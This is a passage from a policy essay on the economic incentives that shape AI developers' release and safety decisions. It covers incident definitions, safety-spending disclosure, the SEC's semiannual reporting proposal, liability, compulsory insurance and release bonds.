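The contract has to define an incident in advance. California's 2025 law on frontier AI offers a starting point, because its list of critical safety incidents includes deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model. An outside panel should decide whether an event qualifies, because executives with $40 million at stake would have a strong reason to argue that it did not. They would also have a strong reason to avoid reporting it.

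### Making safety spending visible

Disclosure addresses the safety cuts that managers make because investors cannot see them. A useful report would state how much a company spends on safety, what share of its computing power goes to safety work, and how much time passes between finishing a model and deciding to release it. It would separate work that brings benefits within a year or two from work with later benefits, and an auditor would check that the company had not changed these categories between reports. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not require these figures.

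Mining provides some evidence that such reports can change behaviour. A 2010 US law required listed mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. Hans Christensen and colleagues found in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017) that injuries and safety citations then fell at these owners' mines relative to mines whose owners did not have to report, but productivity fell too.

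Mines report injuries and violations, but an AI developer would mostly report its effort on safety, which it could inflate for show or pad by relabeling other work. Publishing what outside testers found and which problems the company fixed before release would make inflating and relabeling less rewarding.

### Quarterly reporting as a test case

If frequent reports make managers short-sighted, less frequent ones might help. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Each company would choose its schedule once a year, and the half-year report would contain the same kinds of information as the current quarterly one (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026).

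The comment period on the SEC's proposal to allow optional semiannual reporting ended on 6 July (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). By then the SEC had received roughly 37,000 submissions (The Daily Upside, *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?*). Four professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The change had not become law by late November. A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027 but thought the SEC's reforms might not outlast the current administration.

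Large companies may not switch to semiannual reporting even if the SEC allows it. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) predicts that most of them will keep quarterly reports because investors are used to them and many debt contracts require them. For Anthropic to switch, Nasdaq would also need to change its rule requiring listed companies to give shareholders quarterly figures.

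The strongest evidence for a change comes from *Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018). American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. The paper compares changes in investment at companies that began to report more often with changes at companies that did not. Yearly capital investment at the first group fell by 1.5 to 1.9 per cent of total assets, depending on the definition. Average investment was about 9 per cent of assets, according to the trade magazine *CFO*, so the cut was around a fifth. Efficiency and sales growth later declined too, which suggests that the companies had not just cut wasteful spending.

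Britain required companies to report quarterly from 2007 to 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), by Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal, found no significant change in investment when the requirement began. Fewer than 10 per cent of companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015, and those that stopped did not invest noticeably more.

Both results can be right. British companies could satisfy the rule with a short description of their business instead of full quarterly accounts, so managers may have felt less pressure to improve a particular number. Investors in 2007 also had many more sources of information than investors in 1955. The British study is closer to the present proposal because it covers a modern market and the removal of a requirement, but so few companies stopped reporting that it could have missed a moderate effect.

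In the experiment *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, frequent reports made participants somewhat more short-termist and did not reduce overinvestment. When participants could announce their investment plans, overinvestment fell, but only if they reported infrequently. How often investors report may matter too. Fuqua School of Business' *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders* describes research in which fund managers became more short-sighted when they had to disclose their own investments more often.

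If an AI developer published its accounts every six months instead of every quarter, a short delay would be less conspicuous. A delay that lowered one quarter's revenue by 16 per cent would lower revenue for the half-year by only about 8 per cent. Outsiders would see the company's accounts less often, but the developer could avoid part of this problem by reporting safety figures every three months.

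### Releases that patient owners would approve

Longer horizons bring an executive's interests closer to the owners' interests, but not to those of people outside the company. Suppose the incident in the five-year example would also cost other people $500 billion, none of which they could recover. The table shows the expected effects of an early release at three levels of added risk.

| Added chance of an incident | Patient owners | Executive who must hold | Executive who must hold and repay | Other people |
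|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | –$0.8 billion | –$0.2 million | –$0.8 million | –$20 billion |
| 3 points | +$0.4 billion | +$0.1 million | –$0.4 million | –$15 billion |
| 1 point | +$2.8 billion | +$0.6 million | +$0.4 million | –$5 billion |

At 3 points, the holding rule aligns the executive with the patient owners, and both favour the release, but other people still face an expected loss of $15 billion. The repayment clause makes the executive more cautious than the owners, so a board that cared only about shareholders would have no reason to adopt it. A regulator might have to require it.

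At 1 point, even the repayment clause fails, and everyone at the company gains from hurrying. Someone has to make the company bear more of the loss.

### Liability, insurance and bonds

If the law made the company compensate its victims, an incident could take all of its $200 billion value instead of 60 per cent. An early release that raised the chance of an incident by 3 percentage points would then lose the owners $2 billion on average, so they would wait. If it raised the chance by only 1 point, they would still gain $2 billion on average, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth.

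Liability also delays payment until after the harm, so a manager who plans to leave before then may ignore it. Compulsory insurance can bring part of the cost forward. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing at least $20 billion of damage and buys insurance for that amount. The expected claim is $200 million a year, so the premium would be at least that. If better containment halved the risk, the company could save $100 million at the next renewal, soon enough to matter even to a manager with a two-year horizon.

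Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If an incident would cost other people $500 billion, the premium would reflect only 4 per cent of their expected loss. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay a $20 billion claim itself, so insurance would mainly help by charging the developer before any incident and subjecting it to the insurer's inspections.

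The evidence from pollution insurance is mixed, but it favours insuring against disasters. Trout cites studies in which cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for major dangers such as leaking storage tanks reduced harm. The insurer that covers American nuclear plants employs engineers to inspect them and sets premiums partly by what they find. AI developers would need a comparable specialist insurer, because existing policies almost certainly exclude many catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure.

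Insurers also face short-term pressures. An underwriter, who decides which risks to accept and at what price, may sell cheap cover today and leave the claims to a successor. Insurers competing hard for customers may also charge too little and ask for fewer precautions. Regulation limits these temptations. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence.

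Delayed harm is the hardest kind for insurers to price. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the largest lawsuits came decades later, when insurers could no longer correct the old premiums. An AI model released in 2027 might likewise cause harm in 2035. The premium for a policy that covers only claims made in 2027 would not reflect that harm. The premium for a policy that covered the release indefinitely would, but the insurer would have to estimate the risk without any past claims.

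Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. Such a mutual could spread the cost of safety research and let developers monitor one another. An ordinary captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, would be unsuitable because it would share the parent's overconfidence and wish to win the AI race.

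A single insurer could still keep safety standards low if courts judged negligence by industry practice. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its competitors. The insurer then gains less from legal arguments and more from preventing accidents. Developers that owned the insurer might still agree on lenient inspections, so a regulator should check whether premiums ever rise after an inspection finds problems.

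A bond doesn't require anyone to forecast every possible claim. The developer puts up money before a release and loses it if a defined incident occurs within, say, five years. Texas began requiring bonds from all oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that some of the smallest producers left the industry and that environmental damage fell.

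Managers may treat a cash deposit as money that will be returned after they have left. If a surety, a financial firm that guarantees the payment for a yearly fee, charges riskier developers more, the cost of that risk becomes immediate. The guarantee has to come from outside the company. American regulators let large coal producers promise to pay for their own clean-up, and when three of them went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, more than $2 billion of those promises had no other financial backing.
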